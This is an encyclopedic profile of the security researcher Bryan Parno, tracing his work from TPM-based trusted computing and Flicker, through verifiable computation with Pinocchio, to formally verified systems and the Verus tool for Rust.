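# Bryan Parno: career and research, from trusted computing to verified software

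## Career, collaborators and awards

Bryan Parno is a computer security researcher at Carnegie Mellon University (CMU) in Pittsburgh, where he is the Kavčić-Moura Professor of Electrical and Computer Engineering and Computer Science and leads the Secure Foundations Lab. Most of his work concerns how a user can know what a computer is really doing. A user sees only what the machine displays, and an attacker who controls the machine controls the display. The problem is harder with a rented server in someone else's data centre, because the customer never sees the machine. Parno has approached the problem through security hardware that reports which software a computer has loaded, cryptographic proofs that accompany a computed result, and mathematical proofs about the program itself.

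The trusted computing base (TCB) of a system is all the hardware and software that must behave correctly for a security guarantee to hold. When someone types a password into a bank's website, the TCB for keeping that password secret includes the browser, the operating system and the processor, since a fault in any of them can expose it. In much of his early research, Parno tried to make the TCB smaller.

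A specification is a precise mathematical statement of what a program must do. For a program that sorts a list of numbers, the specification has two clauses: no number in the output is larger than the one after it, and the output contains exactly the numbers of the input, each appearing as often as it did there. Without the second clause, a program that always returned an empty list would count as correct.

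Formal verification uses a machine-checked proof to show that a program meets its specification on every possible input. Testing a sorting program on a million lists, by contrast, doesn't guarantee that it will sort the next one correctly. The proof also comes before anyone runs the program, which is why *Verus* (2024), which Parno wrote with Lattuada, Hance and others, describes verification as a way to remove bugs before software ships. But verification historically "required heroic amounts of human effort", as Parno wrote in *Keynote* (2026), the abstract of a talk on the Verus tool, and reducing that effort has become a large part of his research.

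### Career

Parno took his bachelor's degree at Harvard College. In 2004, he and Mema Roussopoulos published a study of how to defend a peer-to-peer system for preserving digital documents. It is the earliest journal article on his page in dblp, a public bibliography of computer science. He completed a master's thesis at CMU on detecting cloned devices in sensor networks in May 2005. He stayed there for a PhD under Adrian Perrig, which he finished in May 2010 with a dissertation on extending a user's trust in one device to software on ordinary computers.

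He then spent six years as a researcher at Microsoft Research, according to the biography on his website. His teaching record suggests that he returned to CMU between spring 2016, when he taught a course on systems verification at the University of Washington with Zach Tatlock and Xi Wang, and spring 2017, the date of the first CMU course in his *Current Teaching*. That course, Verifying Complex Systems, began with a version of the question that runs through his research, which is how to tell whether the software that controls finances, cars and medical devices is correct, secure or reliable. Parno told prospective students that testing for these properties was "notoriously difficult and ineffective". He also thought that verification might have reached an inflection point, because several research groups had recently proved rigorous properties of operating-system kernels, compilers, cryptographic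 libraries and distributed systems.

Since then he has mostly taught two courses. He taught Introduction to Computer Security every autumn from 2018 to 2024. It trains students to define a security goal precisely and then think like an adversary. Secure Software Systems, a spring course, is based on the premise that poor design and engineering cause most security vulnerabilities in deployed systems. It covers trusted computing and code that carries its own proof, as well as more common defences such as testing and static analysis (inspecting a program without running it).

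By April 2019 Parno was an associate professor in both Computer Science and Electrical and Computer Engineering, according to Tkacik's report for the university, *Researchers Release Security Software To Defend Against Cyberattacks* (2019). He still had that rank in 2023, according to *CyLab Faculty Earn Two 'Test of Time' Awards*, a news item from SoS-VO, an online community for security research. The biography that accompanied his 2026 keynote lists him as a Kavčić-Moura Professor. Carnegie Mellon University set up several professorships of this name to give long-term support to scholars whose discoveries could affect how people live with technology, according to its *Radu Marculescu Receives Kavčić-Moura Professorship* (2018). Kavčić and his team had invented methods that let disk-drive circuits read data from high-speed magnetic disks more accurately.

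### Collaborators and students

Perrig was Parno's closest collaborator during the doctoral years. They worked with Jonathan McCune, another CMU researcher, on running sensitive code while trusting as little of the surrounding computer as possible. This work produced the Flicker system in 2008, and the three published a short book, *Bootstrapping Trust in Modern Computers*, in 2011. Virgil Gligor joined Parno and Perrig for the sensor-network research and later for work on a safer environment for security applications. During these years Parno also wrote papers on phishing, vehicle network security and attacks that flood a network so that legitimate users cannot connect.

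Before he left CMU, Parno began working on verifiable computation, in which an untrusted machine returns a result together with a proof that the result is correct. He, Rosario Gennaro and Craig Gentry released their first paper on it in 2009. Mariana Raykova joined the effort while Parno was at Microsoft, and the two worked with Gentry and the Microsoft researcher Jon Howell to build Pinocchio, a 2013 system that brought the method close to practical use. Parno also worked on verified software with Howell, Chris Hawblitzel and Jay Lorch. All four were co-authors of Ironclad Apps (2014), which applied formal verification to a complete software stack, and IronFleet (2015), which applied it to programs spread over several machines.

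Parno continued to work with his Microsoft collaborators after moving back to Pittsburgh. Hawblitzel, Howell and Lorch all co-wrote the 2024 paper on Verus, a tool for proving Rust programs correct. Andrea Lattuada, its first author, had already worked with Parno on a verified storage system in 2020. Marijn Heule, a specialist in automated reasoning, has worked with Parno's students on a practical problem in verification, where a small and irrelevant edit to a program can make an automatic proof fail. Parno also worked with Matt Fredrikson and Corina Păsăreanu on a separate group of papers, published in 2021 and 2022, on guarantees for neural networks.

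Several of Parno's former students and postdoctoral researchers now hold research posts of their own:

- Aymeric Fromherz, whom Parno advised jointly with Păsăreanu, became a permanent researcher at Inria, the French national institute for computer science. His 2021 thesis on low-level, high-assurance programming won a dissertation award from the security group of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM).
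- Jay Bosamiya, a doctoral student from 2017 to 2024, is a senior researcher in the security group at Microsoft Research.
- Travis Hance, whose 2024 thesis dealt with verifying concurrent systems code, works at the Max Planck Institute for Software Systems in Germany.
- Joshua Gancher, a postdoctoral researcher in the lab from 2021 to 2024, became a professor at Northeastern University.
- Stephanos Matsumoto, who finished his doctorate in 2019 with a thesis on the certificates that identify websites, joined the faculty of Olin College.

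Hance has continued to work on Verus from outside the lab. He wrote a paper on the tool's mathematical foundations with Laila Elbeheiry, Derek Dreyer and Yusuke Matsushita. Parno was not an author of the paper, which won a distinguished paper award at PLDI 2026, a leading conference on programming languages. The conference gave that award to 10 of its 115 accepted papers, according to Saarland Informatics Campus' *MPI researchers receive Distinguished Paper Award at PLDI 2026* (2026).

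### Cloned sensors and app permissions

Two of Parno's better-known papers stand apart from the main line of his research. The earlier one, written with Perrig and Gligor in 2005, concerns sensor networks, which consist of many cheap wireless devices that measure things such as temperature or movement and pass the readings along. The devices have little physical protection, so an attacker can capture one, copy its secret keys and plant clones around the network, where other devices will accept them as genuine. A central station could look for duplicates, but this defence fails if the attacker disables the station. Votes among neighbouring devices do not detect clones that are far apart.

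The 2005 paper proposes spreading the work of detecting cloned devices across the whole network. Each device signs a statement of its location, and its neighbours forward the statement to randomly chosen devices, which act as witnesses. A clone has to issue a statement with the same identity but a different location. Any witness that receives both statements has proof of the cloning and can alert the rest of the network.

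The number of witnesses can be small, for the same reason that a fairly small group of people probably includes two with the same birthday. If each statement reaches *w* random witnesses in a network of *n* devices, the chance that no witness receives both of two conflicting statements is roughly e^(−*w*²/*n*). In a network of 10,000 devices, 100 witnesses per statement would expose a pair of clones about 63% of the time, and 200 witnesses about 98%. In a more efficient variant from the same paper, the devices along the forwarding route also keep a copy, so each statement leaves a line of copies across the network, and a clone is detected wherever the lines of two conflicting statements cross.

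The other paper, *User-Driven Access Control* (2012), deals with permissions on phones and similar devices. Parno, then at Microsoft, wrote it with first author Franziska Roesner, Tadayoshi Kohno and three others. Operating systems of the time isolated apps from one another but still needed a way to decide when an app could use the camera or read the user's data. Some interrupted the user with a prompt, and Android showed a list of permissions at installation, but studies had found that people ignored both.

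The paper's alternative is to infer permission from an action the user would take anyway. For example, the operating system supplies a camera button, which a photo app places on its screen. Pressing the button both takes the picture and grants the app access to the camera, which an app cannot get without showing the button. The system checks that the user, not the app, pressed the button and that the app has not disguised or covered it.

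Parno also worked on this problem for the web. In *Embassies* (2013), he, Howell and John Douceur proposed that a browser should treat websites as a data centre treats its customers, giving each an isolated space to run any software. A data centre already has to withstand malicious customers, so under this design following a link would never be dangerous in itself. Parno writes that Windows and iOS incorporated his research on application models, but he does not name the features, so the extent of its influence is hard to judge.

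### Awards and service

Parno was recognised early for his dissertation and later for work that had lasted or reached practice. ACM gave him its Doctoral Dissertation Award for 2010, on CMU's nomination, and made him a Senior Member in 2017. His most recent major individual award is the 2024 IEEE Cybersecurity Award for Practice, which recognises transformative security capabilities that people have put to use. The IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy lists him as a recipient in *Past IEEE Cybersecurity Awards for Practice*, but his own biography does not mention the award.

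| Year | Honour | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | ACM Doctoral Dissertation Award | Dissertation on extending trust to ordinary computers |
| 2011 | Forbes 30 Under 30, Science list | Early-career research |
| After his return to CMU | Joel and Ruth Spira Excellence in Teaching Award | Teaching |
| 2017–2024 | Five distinguished paper awards | Papers on verified systems |
| 2019 or later | IEEE Security and Privacy Test-of-Time Award | Detection of cloned sensors (2005) |
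| 2023 | IEEE Security and Privacy Test-of-Time Award | Pinocchio (2013) |
| 2024 | Intel Hardware Security Academic Test of Time Award | Flicker (2008) |
| 2024 | IEEE Cybersecurity Award for Practice | Theory and practice of end-to-end secure systems |

Pinocchio and the sensor-network paper each won an IEEE test-of-time award. Parno's biography mentions only one of these, in a sentence about verifiable computation, which makes it the award for Pinocchio. The symposium started the award in 2019, SoS-VO reports, and in 2023 the committee considered papers from 2011 to 2013. Flicker, which won an award from Intel, isolates sensitive code while adding as few as 250 lines to what a user must trust, according to SoS-VO's *CyLab Researchers Win Two 'Test of Time' Awards at USENIX 2024*.

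Parno counts six distinguished paper awards, but only five of his papers have an award with exactly that name. Those papers cover cryptographic code (2017), concurrent programs (2020), isolating untrusted software (2022), verifying large systems (2022) and repairing failed proofs (2024). The sixth award is probably the best paper award given at a major operating-systems conference in 2025 for Basilisk, a tool for proving distributed protocols correct.

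Parno was programme co-chair of the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy in 2017 and 2018, sharing responsibility for choosing its papers. By his own account, he became vice chair of the IEEE Computer Society's Technical Committee on Security and Privacy in 2020 and chaired it from 2022 to 2024.

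## Trusting a computer through hardware evidence or cryptographic proof

Parno first tried to establish what a computer is doing by starting from something small that the user already trusts. Parno's dissertation, *Trust Extension as a Mechanism for Secure Code Execution on Commodity Computers* (2010), begins with the observation that consumers and businesses choose ordinary computers for their many features, good speed and low price. Systems designed for security from the ground up tend to abandon those goals, and they take years to build while the market moves on. Parno's example is the VAX VMM security kernel, a secure core for VAX computers. Its makers spent eight years on it but never deployed it, partly because it did not support Ethernet, which had become essential by the time they finished.

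If people keep their ordinary computers, with millions of lines of flawed code, security has to work alongside that code. In his dissertation, Parno assumes that the user has one small trustworthy device, such as a special-purpose USB key or a phone. He then extends that trust to a security chip in the user's computer, to the few pieces of code that handle secrets, and eventually to other people's computers. Everything else on the user's computer remains unchanged and untrusted.

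The claim about ground-up systems is the weakest part of this argument, because the failure of a few older projects does not show that every such system must fail. Parno's later work on Ironclad Apps, which verified a complete software stack, was closer to the approach he had argued against here.

### Recording and reporting what a computer has loaded

The security chip, called the Trusted Platform Module (TPM), records what software a computer has loaded and can sign that record. More than 200 million computers already had a TPM when Parno wrote. The record depends on a cryptographic hash function H, which turns any file into a short string of fixed length. Nobody can feasibly find two files that give the same string.

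The TPM keeps the record in a few protected registers. Software cannot write a value of its own choosing into a register. It can only submit a hash, which the chip combines with what is already there (‖ means joining two strings end to end):

new value = H(old value ‖ hash of loaded code)

When the computer starts, the register holds 0. Permanent code in the machine hashes the BIOS, the first software to run, and submits the hash B to the register before starting the BIOS. The BIOS does the same for the bootloader (L), the bootloader for the operating system (O), and the operating system for an application (A). The register then holds H(H(H(H(0‖B)‖L)‖O)‖A). Because each program's hash is submitted before the program runs, malware cannot keep its own hash out of the register. Once running, it can add hashes but cannot remove any without rebooting, which ends its control of the machine.

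In attestation, a computer sends a remote party, the verifier, a signed report of what code it is running. The verifier first sends a fresh random number, so nobody can answer with an old report. The TPM signs this number and the register values with a private key that only the chip can use. Software on the computer sends back the signature and a list of everything loaded. The verifier recomputes the chain of hashes from the list and compares the result with the signed value. Any omission or alteration in the list changes the result, so the list can safely pass through software that the verifier does not trust.

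The verifier still has to decide whether to trust each program on the list. On an ordinary computer, the list includes the whole operating system, and a flaw in it could undermine everything else.

### Flicker

McCune, Parno and colleagues (2008), in *Flicker*, found a way to cut the list down to the sensitive code alone. They used an instruction, then new in AMD and Intel processors, that starts a protected program at any moment without a reboot. Its designers meant it for launching a whole layer of secure system software. One candidate for that layer, Xen, would have added almost 50,000 lines to the TCB, not counting the operating system that manages it. Flicker uses the instruction to run a small piece of one application and then hands the machine back. On an AMD computer, a session goes as follows:

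1. A helper module saves the state of the operating system and pauses it.
2. The special instruction blocks interrupts, debuggers and other devices' access to the protected memory, so that nothing already on the machine can interfere.
3. The same instruction resets one TPM register to zero and enters the hash of the sensitive code. No other software command can reset this register, and an ordinary reboot gives it a different starting value.
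4. The sensitive code runs, and Flicker wipes its secrets from memory.
5. Flicker adds the hashes of the inputs and outputs to the register, then a fixed closing value that prevents later software from passing off its own entries as part of the session.
6. The operating system resumes and asks the TPM to sign the register for the verifier.

The verifier then has to judge only one small program. An attacker who controls the operating system can block the attestation but cannot forge one.

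The TPM can also seal data, or encrypt it so that the chip will decrypt it only while a particular program is running. McCune and colleagues used this to protect passwords for logging in to a server remotely. A first session creates a pair of keys, seals the private one and sends the public one to the user's computer, which encrypts the password with it. A second session recovers the private key, decrypts the password and outputs only a hash of it. The rest of the server can compare this hash with its password file without having access to the unencrypted password.

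Flicker adds at least 250 lines to the TCB. The password program also needs code for cryptography, memory management and communication with the TPM. Flicker's core and the modules that the paper lists for these jobs total about 4,400 lines, still less than a tenth the size of Xen.

This approach added delays, nearly all from waiting for the TPM. Starting a session took about 14 milliseconds (ms), but signing an attestation took 973 ms and unsealing stored data about 900 ms. Someone logging in waited 1.2 seconds for the password prompt instead of 0.2, and almost another second after entering the password.

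Flicker's overhead took up a smaller share of longer sessions. The team tested a program for volunteer computing, in which people lend spare computer time to research projects. Overhead was 47% of session time when a session did one second of useful work, and 10% when it did eight seconds. Volunteer projects often send the same job to several machines and compare the answers. With two seconds of work per session, Flicker already wasted less computing time than sending each job to three machines.

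The rest of the computer freezes during a session, and keystrokes can get lost. The team worried more about damage to files in transit. To test for it, they copied large files while sessions averaging 8.3 seconds ran almost back to back, and every file arrived intact.

The dissertation also applies the idea to networks, in a system called Assayer. A small trusted program on each computer labels outgoing traffic with information that network filters can use against spam, floods of malicious traffic and worms. Checking a label on every packet reduced the capacity of a fast link by 3.7% to 18.3%.

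### The cuckoo attack

All of this assumes that the verifier has the public key of the right TPM. In *Bootstrapping Trust in a “Trusted” Platform* (2008), Parno pointed out that people sitting in front of their own computers usually have no way to get it. If a user's trusted device sends a question to the local TPM, malware can forward it to a TPM in a computer that the attacker owns. The answer carries a valid signature and a genuine manufacturer's certificate. Because the certificate shows only that the key belongs to some TPM, the user can't detect the switch, concludes that the local computer is clean, and types secrets into it. Parno called this the cuckoo attack, after the bird that replaces other birds' eggs with its own.

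Disconnecting the network does not solve the problem, because TPMs are built to resist software attacks, not physical ones. An attacker with physical access to the chip can extract its private key beforehand and give it to the malware. Timing the answers does not work either, because a TPM takes half a second or more to sign, long enough for a signal at the speed of light to circle the earth about four times.

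To locate the error, Parno wrote the user's assumptions as logical formulas and derived from them the contradiction that the computer is both trusted and untrusted. He traced this contradiction to the rule that users must rely on the computer to identify its TPM. A remedy therefore has to give the user a more reliable connection to the chip.

Parno thought a special port wired directly to the TPM would be the most secure option, but hardware makers would have to agree on a new connector. Of the remedies that seemed practical, he preferred that the manufacturer supply a hash of the TPM's public key as letters and digits for the user to type into the trusted device, though the user would have to copy a complicated string correctly. A barcode would avoid the typing, but the user would then have to trust a smartphone with a camera, and smartphones were becoming too complex for that. He also considered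 a special button, a protected BIOS that displays the key after a reboot, and a certificate linking the TPM to a particular machine. None of these options fully satisfied him, and he left the problem open.

### What a hash cannot show

Even when the right TPM responds, attestation identifies code without showing that it is correct, since a flawed program also has a valid hash. The TPM also records a program only when it loads, so the record stays the same if an attacker later exploits a flaw to overwrite, say, the variable that marks a user as an administrator.

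Parno argued that identity is nevertheless the right thing for hardware to report, because a verifier can infer other properties from it. For example, if a program contains checks on its own behaviour, a verifier can tell from its hash that the checks are there. A report that a program followed its intended course means little if the verifier doesn't know which program it is, since a malicious program can follow its intended course while sending the user's data to an attacker.

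The argument is convincing, but the verifier still needs a reason to believe that the code with a given hash is correct. A small TCB makes it more feasible to prove this mathematically, as Parno and others later did for the isolating code in a system called Komodo.

### Verifiable computation

Flicker also assumes that nobody has tampered with the computer's hardware, which a customer who rents a server cannot check. Parno, Gennaro and Gentry's work on verifiable computation, the last part of the dissertation, requires no trusted hardware on the rented machine. In their definition, a client asks an untrusted machine, the worker, to compute a function F on a series of inputs. The client must be able to verify that each result is correct, and preparing the inputs and checking the results must take the client substantially less effort than computing F.

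Their scheme represents F as a circuit of logic gates. The client scrambles the circuit so that each wire carries one of two random strings, one standing for 0 and the other for 1. A worker that evaluates the circuit obtains only the string for the correct output, so the string is evidence that the worker did the computation. A scrambled circuit is safe for only one use. To reuse it, the client encrypts the strings with fully homomorphic encryption, which allows computation on encrypted data. The encryption also hides the inputs and outputs from the worker. Setup takes time proportional to the size of the circuit. After that, the client's work depends only on the length of the input and the result.

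The encryption made the scheme too slow to be practical. In their 2013 paper *Pinocchio*, Parno, Howell and colleagues estimated that the early general-purpose schemes would take between hundreds and trillions of years to produce or check a single proof. The scheme also required the client to keep the checking key secret, and letting a worker learn whether its answer had passed could expose the system to attack.

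### From a program to polynomials

Pinocchio avoids both problems by using a different representation of programs, which Parno had developed with Gennaro, Gentry and Raykova. A compiler turns a program written in a subset of C into a circuit of additions and multiplications. It writes out loops in full, and for a comparison such as *a* ≥ *b* it splits the numbers into bits, which requires many extra multiplications. Each multiplication then becomes a condition on polynomials. Additions create almost no extra work because they can be folded into the inputs of the multiplications.

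Take the calculation (2·3)·4 = 24, which has two multiplication gates. Assign the first gate to the point x = 1 and the second to x = 2:

| Gate | Left input | Right input | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| x = 1 | 2 | 3 | 6 |
| x = 2 | 6 | 4 | 24 |
| Line through both values | 4x − 2 | x + 2 | 18x − 12 |

Now multiply the two input lines and subtract the output line:

(4x − 2)(x + 2) − (18x − 12) = 4x² − 12x + 8 = 4(x − 1)(x − 2)

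At x = 1, the left-hand side is the product of the first gate's inputs minus its output, so it is zero exactly when that gate multiplied correctly. The same holds for the second gate at x = 2. A polynomial is zero at both points exactly when (x − 1)(x − 2) divides it, so a single division checks both gates, and a single division would also check every gate in a program with a million of them.

If the worker claims the answer is 25, the output line becomes 19x − 13 and the difference becomes 4x² − 13x + 9. That polynomial is 0 at x = 1 but −1 at x = 2, so (x − 1)(x − 2) does not divide it.

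A client who had to read these polynomials would save no work, because they grow with the computation, so Pinocchio checks them at a single secret point *s*. Call the difference p, the divisor t and the quotient h. If the worker computed correctly, p(s) = h(s)·t(s) at every point *s*. At s = 5, this gives 48 = 4·12. The false answer gives p(5) = 44, but a worker who knew that *s* was 5 could still pass the check by claiming that h(5) = 44/12, so *s* has to stay secret.

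The worker therefore receives the powers of *s* only as exponents, in numbers such as g^s and g^(s²), from which nobody can feasibly recover *s*. It can still add the hidden values and multiply them by known numbers, which is enough to build the proof. The client checks the proof with an operation called a pairing, which can multiply two hidden values. A cheating worker must choose its polynomials without knowing where the client will test them. Its chance of success is roughly 1 in 2^128.

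The full protocol also stops the worker from making up polynomials unrelated to the program. Extra terms in the proof force it to build all three lines from fixed pieces that describe the circuit, and to use the same value wherever a wire appears. In the example, the first gate outputs 6, so the second gate must take 6 as its input. The checker supplies the client's inputs and the claimed result, so the worker cannot substitute others.

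The worker can also add random multiples of t to its polynomials. The division still works, and the proof becomes zero-knowledge, meaning that it reveals nothing about the private data the worker used beyond what the result itself reveals.

Pinocchio still requires some trust. Its security depends on assumptions about elliptic curves, some of which are hard to test. Anyone who keeps *s* after making the keys can forge proofs. This is not a risk for clients who make their own keys, but other people who use those keys have to trust whoever made them.

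### Costs and later use

A Pinocchio proof is 288 bytes long, whatever the size of the program. Checking it usually takes about 10 ms, although public checking, which anyone can do, takes longer when there are many inputs and outputs. Parno and colleagues took these measurements on one core of a laptop:

| Task | Running it directly | Making the proof | Public check | Check with a secret key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
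| Multiplying two 110 × 110 matrices | 15.5 ms | 1,127.8 s | 882.2 ms | 15.4 ms |
| Evaluating a large polynomial in five variables | 12.9 ms | 711.6 s | 12.7 ms | 11.1 ms |
| Finding shortest paths among 24 points | 0.3 ms | 850.2 s | 48.9 ms | 10.8 ms |
| Computing a SHA-1 hash | under 0.1 ms | 15.7 s | 11.1 ms | 9.9 ms |

Making the proof for the matrix multiplication took about 73,000 times as long as the multiplication itself. The paper cites an estimate that computing in the cloud costs a small business about 60 times less than computing locally, so a proof that multiplies the work by more than 60 cancels the saving. Pinocchio far exceeded that limit. Flicker's overhead was much lower, at 10% on long jobs, but it required users to trust the hardware.

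The extra computation matters less when the checker could not have computed the result because the data are private. A later version of *Pinocchio* reports that by 2016 other researchers had used the system to prove results computed from private data, such as driving-licence photographs held on a server. They had also used it to make Bitcoin transactions anonymous, with proofs that a transaction neither creates nor destroys money.

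Later work made the proofs more efficient. In a set of teaching slides titled *Pinocchio*, Richter (2019) lists a 2016 scheme by the cryptographer Jens Groth as an optimised version of the Pinocchio protocol. Groth's proofs have three elements, compared with Pinocchio's eight. Zcash, a cryptocurrency launched in 2016, used a variant of Pinocchio to hide payment details until it switched to Groth's scheme in 2018. Services called zero-knowledge rollups process many Ethereum transactions outside the main network and publish a short proof that everyone can check, so many users share the cost of making one proof. By 2026 verifiable computation had also produced several start-ups.

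These proofs show only that the worker evaluated the circuit correctly. If Pinocchio's compiler made a mistake in translating the program, the worker could produce a valid proof of the wrong computation. *A Certified Compiler for Verifiable Computing* (Fournet, Keller and Laporte, 2016) addressed this with a compiler that has been proved correct. But if the original program contains a mistake, the worker can still produce a valid proof for a wrong answer.

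## Proving that software is correct

Parno turned to formal verification because strong cryptography is "useless if implemented badly", as he writes on his lab's Carnegie Mellon University page. It also fails if people misapply it or if the rest of the system has weaknesses. Starting in 2014, he and his colleagues built a series of verified systems and later Verus, which reduces the effort of proving software correct.

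### Ironclad, IronFleet and Komodo

Ironclad Apps (2014) combined verification with attestation. A remote server's TPM identified the software, and the team had proved that its every instruction obeys a specification of what the application should do. The proof covered an operating-system kernel, device drivers, cryptographic libraries and four small applications, including a password-hashing service. The team wrote the software in Dafny, a language designed for verification, and then verified the compiled assembly code, so users did not have to trust the compiler. Ironclad needed about five lines of proof for each line of code, according to Lattuada and colleagues.

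IronFleet (2015) dealt with distributed systems, in which several machines work together even though some may fail and messages may be delayed or lost. The team built a library that keeps copies of a service consistent across several machines, and IronKV, a store that divides its data among machines. They proved safety, meaning the system never gives a wrong answer, and liveness, meaning it eventually gives an answer if the network behaves reasonably. Developing the method and both systems took about 3.7 person-years. The replication library's peak throughput was within a factor of 2.4 of that of an unverified equivalent.

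Parno returned to secure hardware with Komodo (2017), which concerns enclaves, regions of memory that the processor shields from the operating system. Like Flicker, an enclave protects sensitive code, but it does so without freezing the rest of the machine. Intel had built enclaves, called SGX, into its processors using a mix of circuits and built-in code about as complex as a small operating-system kernel. Flaws in such a design are hard to fix, and new features may have to wait for new processors.

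Komodo leaves only basic mechanisms, such as memory isolation, in hardware. A small program manages the enclaves, and its makers can update it like any other software. Andrew Ferraiuolo, Andrew Baumann, Hawblitzel and Parno proved that this program meets its specification and that the operating system can neither read nor alter an enclave's contents. Entering and leaving an enclave on an ARM processor took about a tenth as many processor cycles as with SGX, although the two kinds of chip differ too much for an exact comparison.

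### Verified cryptography in everyday software

The fastest cryptographic code is usually assembly language that experts have tuned by hand for one type of processor, which makes it very hard to check. Vale (2017) lets programmers annotate such code and prove it correct. It can also prove that the code's timing and memory accesses do not depend on secret data. If they did, an attacker could measure them to recover a key. The team used Vale to verify several standard algorithms, and some of the verified code ran as fast as leading unverified libraries, or faster.

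Vale became part of Project Everest, which set out to build a verified version of all the software behind HTTPS, the protocol that protects web traffic. The existing software needed emergency patches many times a year. Everest's cryptographic library, EverCrypt (2020), combines Vale's assembly with verified C code and selects the fastest version for the user's processor. It contains about 43,000 lines of C and assembly and runs as fast as good unverified libraries.

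Everest was meant to produce a drop-in replacement for the whole HTTPS library in browsers and servers, but its separate parts are more widely used than the complete stack. According to the abstract of Parno's 2026 keynote, verified code from his research is now used at Microsoft and in Firefox, Python, the Linux kernel and OpenTitan, an open-source security chip. The Linux kernel, for example, uses verified code for Curve25519, which lets two computers agree on a secret key.

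### How Verus checks a program

Few programmers know Dafny or F\*, the verification language behind EverCrypt. Verus works on Rust, a language that Amazon, Google and the Linux kernel's developers already use for low-level software. Programmers write the specification and the proof in Rust as well. The first Verus paper, by Lattuada and colleagues, divides everything in a file into three kinds of code:

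| | Executable code | Specification code | Proof code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Does the work | States what the work should achieve | Helps the solver find a proof |
| Present in the compiled program | Yes | No | No |
| Must always finish | No | Yes | Yes |
| Subject to Rust's ownership checks | Yes | No | Yes |

Verus requires specifications and proofs to finish, because a proof that called itself forever could "prove" anything by circular reasoning. It erases both before compilation, so they do not slow the program down.

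The absolute value of a 32-bit integer makes a good first example. The `ensures` lines state what must be true of the result:

```rust
fn abs(x: i32) -> (result: i32)
    ensures
        result >= 0,
        result == x || result == -x,
{
    if x < 0 { -x } else { x }
}
```

The code looks right, but Verus rejects it. A 32-bit integer can be as low as −2,147,483,648 but only as high as 2,147,483,647, so the smallest integer has no positive counterpart. Gobra's *Basic Specifications*, a tutorial for a similar tool for the Go language, uses the same function and points out that in Go the "absolute value" of this number comes out as −2,147,483,648. The remedy is a condition on the input, which goes above the `ensures` lines:

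```rust
    requires x != i32::MIN
```

Verus now accepts the function, and it reports an error wherever other code might call `abs` with the forbidden value.

To check the function, Verus translates the code and its specification into a logical formula that is true only if a permitted input breaks the specification. It then passes the formula to the SMT solver Z3. If *x* is zero or more, the result is *x*, which satisfies both `ensures` lines. If *x* is negative, the result is −*x*, which lies between 1 and 2,147,483,647 because the smallest integer is excluded. No permitted input makes the formula true, so the function is correct for all 4,294,967,295 permitted inputs.

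The second `ensures` line matters as much as the first, because with `result >= 0` alone, Verus would also accept a function that always returned 0. A programmer might notice the omission when using the function elsewhere, since Verus could not prove that `abs(-5)` equals 5. Verus checks each function separately and, as the Verus project's guide explains, uses only the specification of a called function.

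Proving larger programs correct takes more help from the programmer. For a loop, the programmer supplies an invariant, a statement that remains true after every pass. If a loop searches a list for an upper bound, the invariant might be that the current bound is at least as large as every element seen so far. SMT solvers usually cannot do induction, in which each case of a proof builds on the previous one, so the programmer can write the induction as a proof function that calls itself on a smaller case.

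### How Rust's ownership rules help

Suppose a program holds two lists and changes the second. In C, the lists might share memory, so the change could also alter the first. A verifier for C therefore has to prove that the lists do not overlap, and may have to prove it again after each change. Rust's compiler already prevents this situation in ordinary code. Each value has one owner, and while one part of a program can change a value, no other part can access it. Verus relies on these checks and treats the two lists as separate mathematical objects.

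In the 2024 Verus paper, Lattuada and colleagues measured the benefit by repeatedly adding elements to four lists and checking simple facts about them. Each addition increased Verus's checking time by about 1.6 milliseconds. Dafny's time grew steeply, and F\*'s subset for low-level code did not finish with more than one addition.

Some data structures don't fit Rust's ownership rules. In a doubly linked list, for example, each element points forwards and backwards, so two pointers lead to the same element. Rust programmers usually handle this with code marked "unsafe", which the compiler checks less strictly. Verus instead uses permissions that exist only in the proof and are removed when the program is compiled. Code must hold the permission for a memory location to use it, and the ownership rules prevent code from copying the permission.

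### Proof size, checking time and performance

For the 2024 paper, the team wrote three new verified systems in Verus and translated two existing ones into it: IronKV and a node-replication library that lets many threads share a data structure. Linear Dafny is a version of Dafny with simple ownership rules.

| System | Tool | Lines of code | Lines of proof | Proof lines per line of code | Checking time, one core |
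|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IronKV | Dafny | 1,923 | 8,070 | 4.2 | 445 s |
| IronKV | Verus | 1,533 | 4,509 | 2.9 | 41 s |
| Node replication | Linear Dafny | 730 | 7,828 | 10.7 | 1,089 s |
| Node replication | Verus | 736 | 5,237 | 7.1 | 17 s |
| Page table | Verus | 400 | 5,329 | 13.3 | 63 s |
| Memory allocator | Verus | 3,178 | 13,703 | 4.3 | 262 s |
| Storage log | Verus | 739 | 2,913 | 3.9 | 12 s |

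Verus checked the two translated systems about 11 and 64 times faster than the older tools. The paper's headline claim of 3 to 61 times faster comes from small tests on linked lists, which also compared Verus with other Rust verifiers.

The reduction in proof is harder to interpret, because the team already had a correct design and a successful proof to work from. Lattuada and colleagues acknowledge this, and built the three new systems partly for that reason. Across all five systems, Verus needed 5.1 lines of proof per line of code, about the same as Ironclad a decade earlier. The ratios are not directly comparable, because the newer systems include difficult concurrent code.

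Verus can automate more of the proof for some components. IronKV has a table that records which machine holds which data. Proving one of its operations correct took about 300 lines and several days. The team then restated the problem in a restricted logic without arithmetic. They still had to write the invariant, but a solver could prove automatically that it held. The method did not help with a simple distributed lock, where it replaced a 25-line proof with about 100 lines of setup.

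Most of the verified programs performed about as well as existing software. IronKV was about as fast as the Dafny version, node replication matched the unverified original, and the storage log had similar throughput to a leading unverified library. The page table, which tells the processor where a program's data are in memory, was as fast as an unverified one at adding entries but much slower at removing them, because it also reclaimed empty space.

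The memory allocator performed worst. The team based it on mimalloc but implemented only some of mimalloc's features and optimisations, and it could run only 8 of the 19 mimalloc benchmarks. It matched mimalloc on two of them but took about twice as long on a realistic one (9.7 seconds against 4.6) and 14 times as long on a stress test.

### Tools built on Verus

Parno's group has also built tools that generate verified code for jobs that many programs share. They presented three of them in 2025:

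- **Vest** produces parsers, which turn incoming bytes into structured data, and serialisers, which do the reverse. Its users describe a data format, and Vest generates and verifies the Rust code. The team tested it on three formats, including the messages that open a secure web connection.
- **Verdict** checks the certificates that identify websites. Its users can choose the rules for accepting a certificate, and the team reproduced those of Chrome, Firefox and OpenSSL. They tested it on more than ten million certificates.
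- **OwlC** turns a description of a security protocol, already proved secure, into a verified Rust library. Its two new case studies were WireGuard, which creates private network connections, and a standard for public-key encryption.

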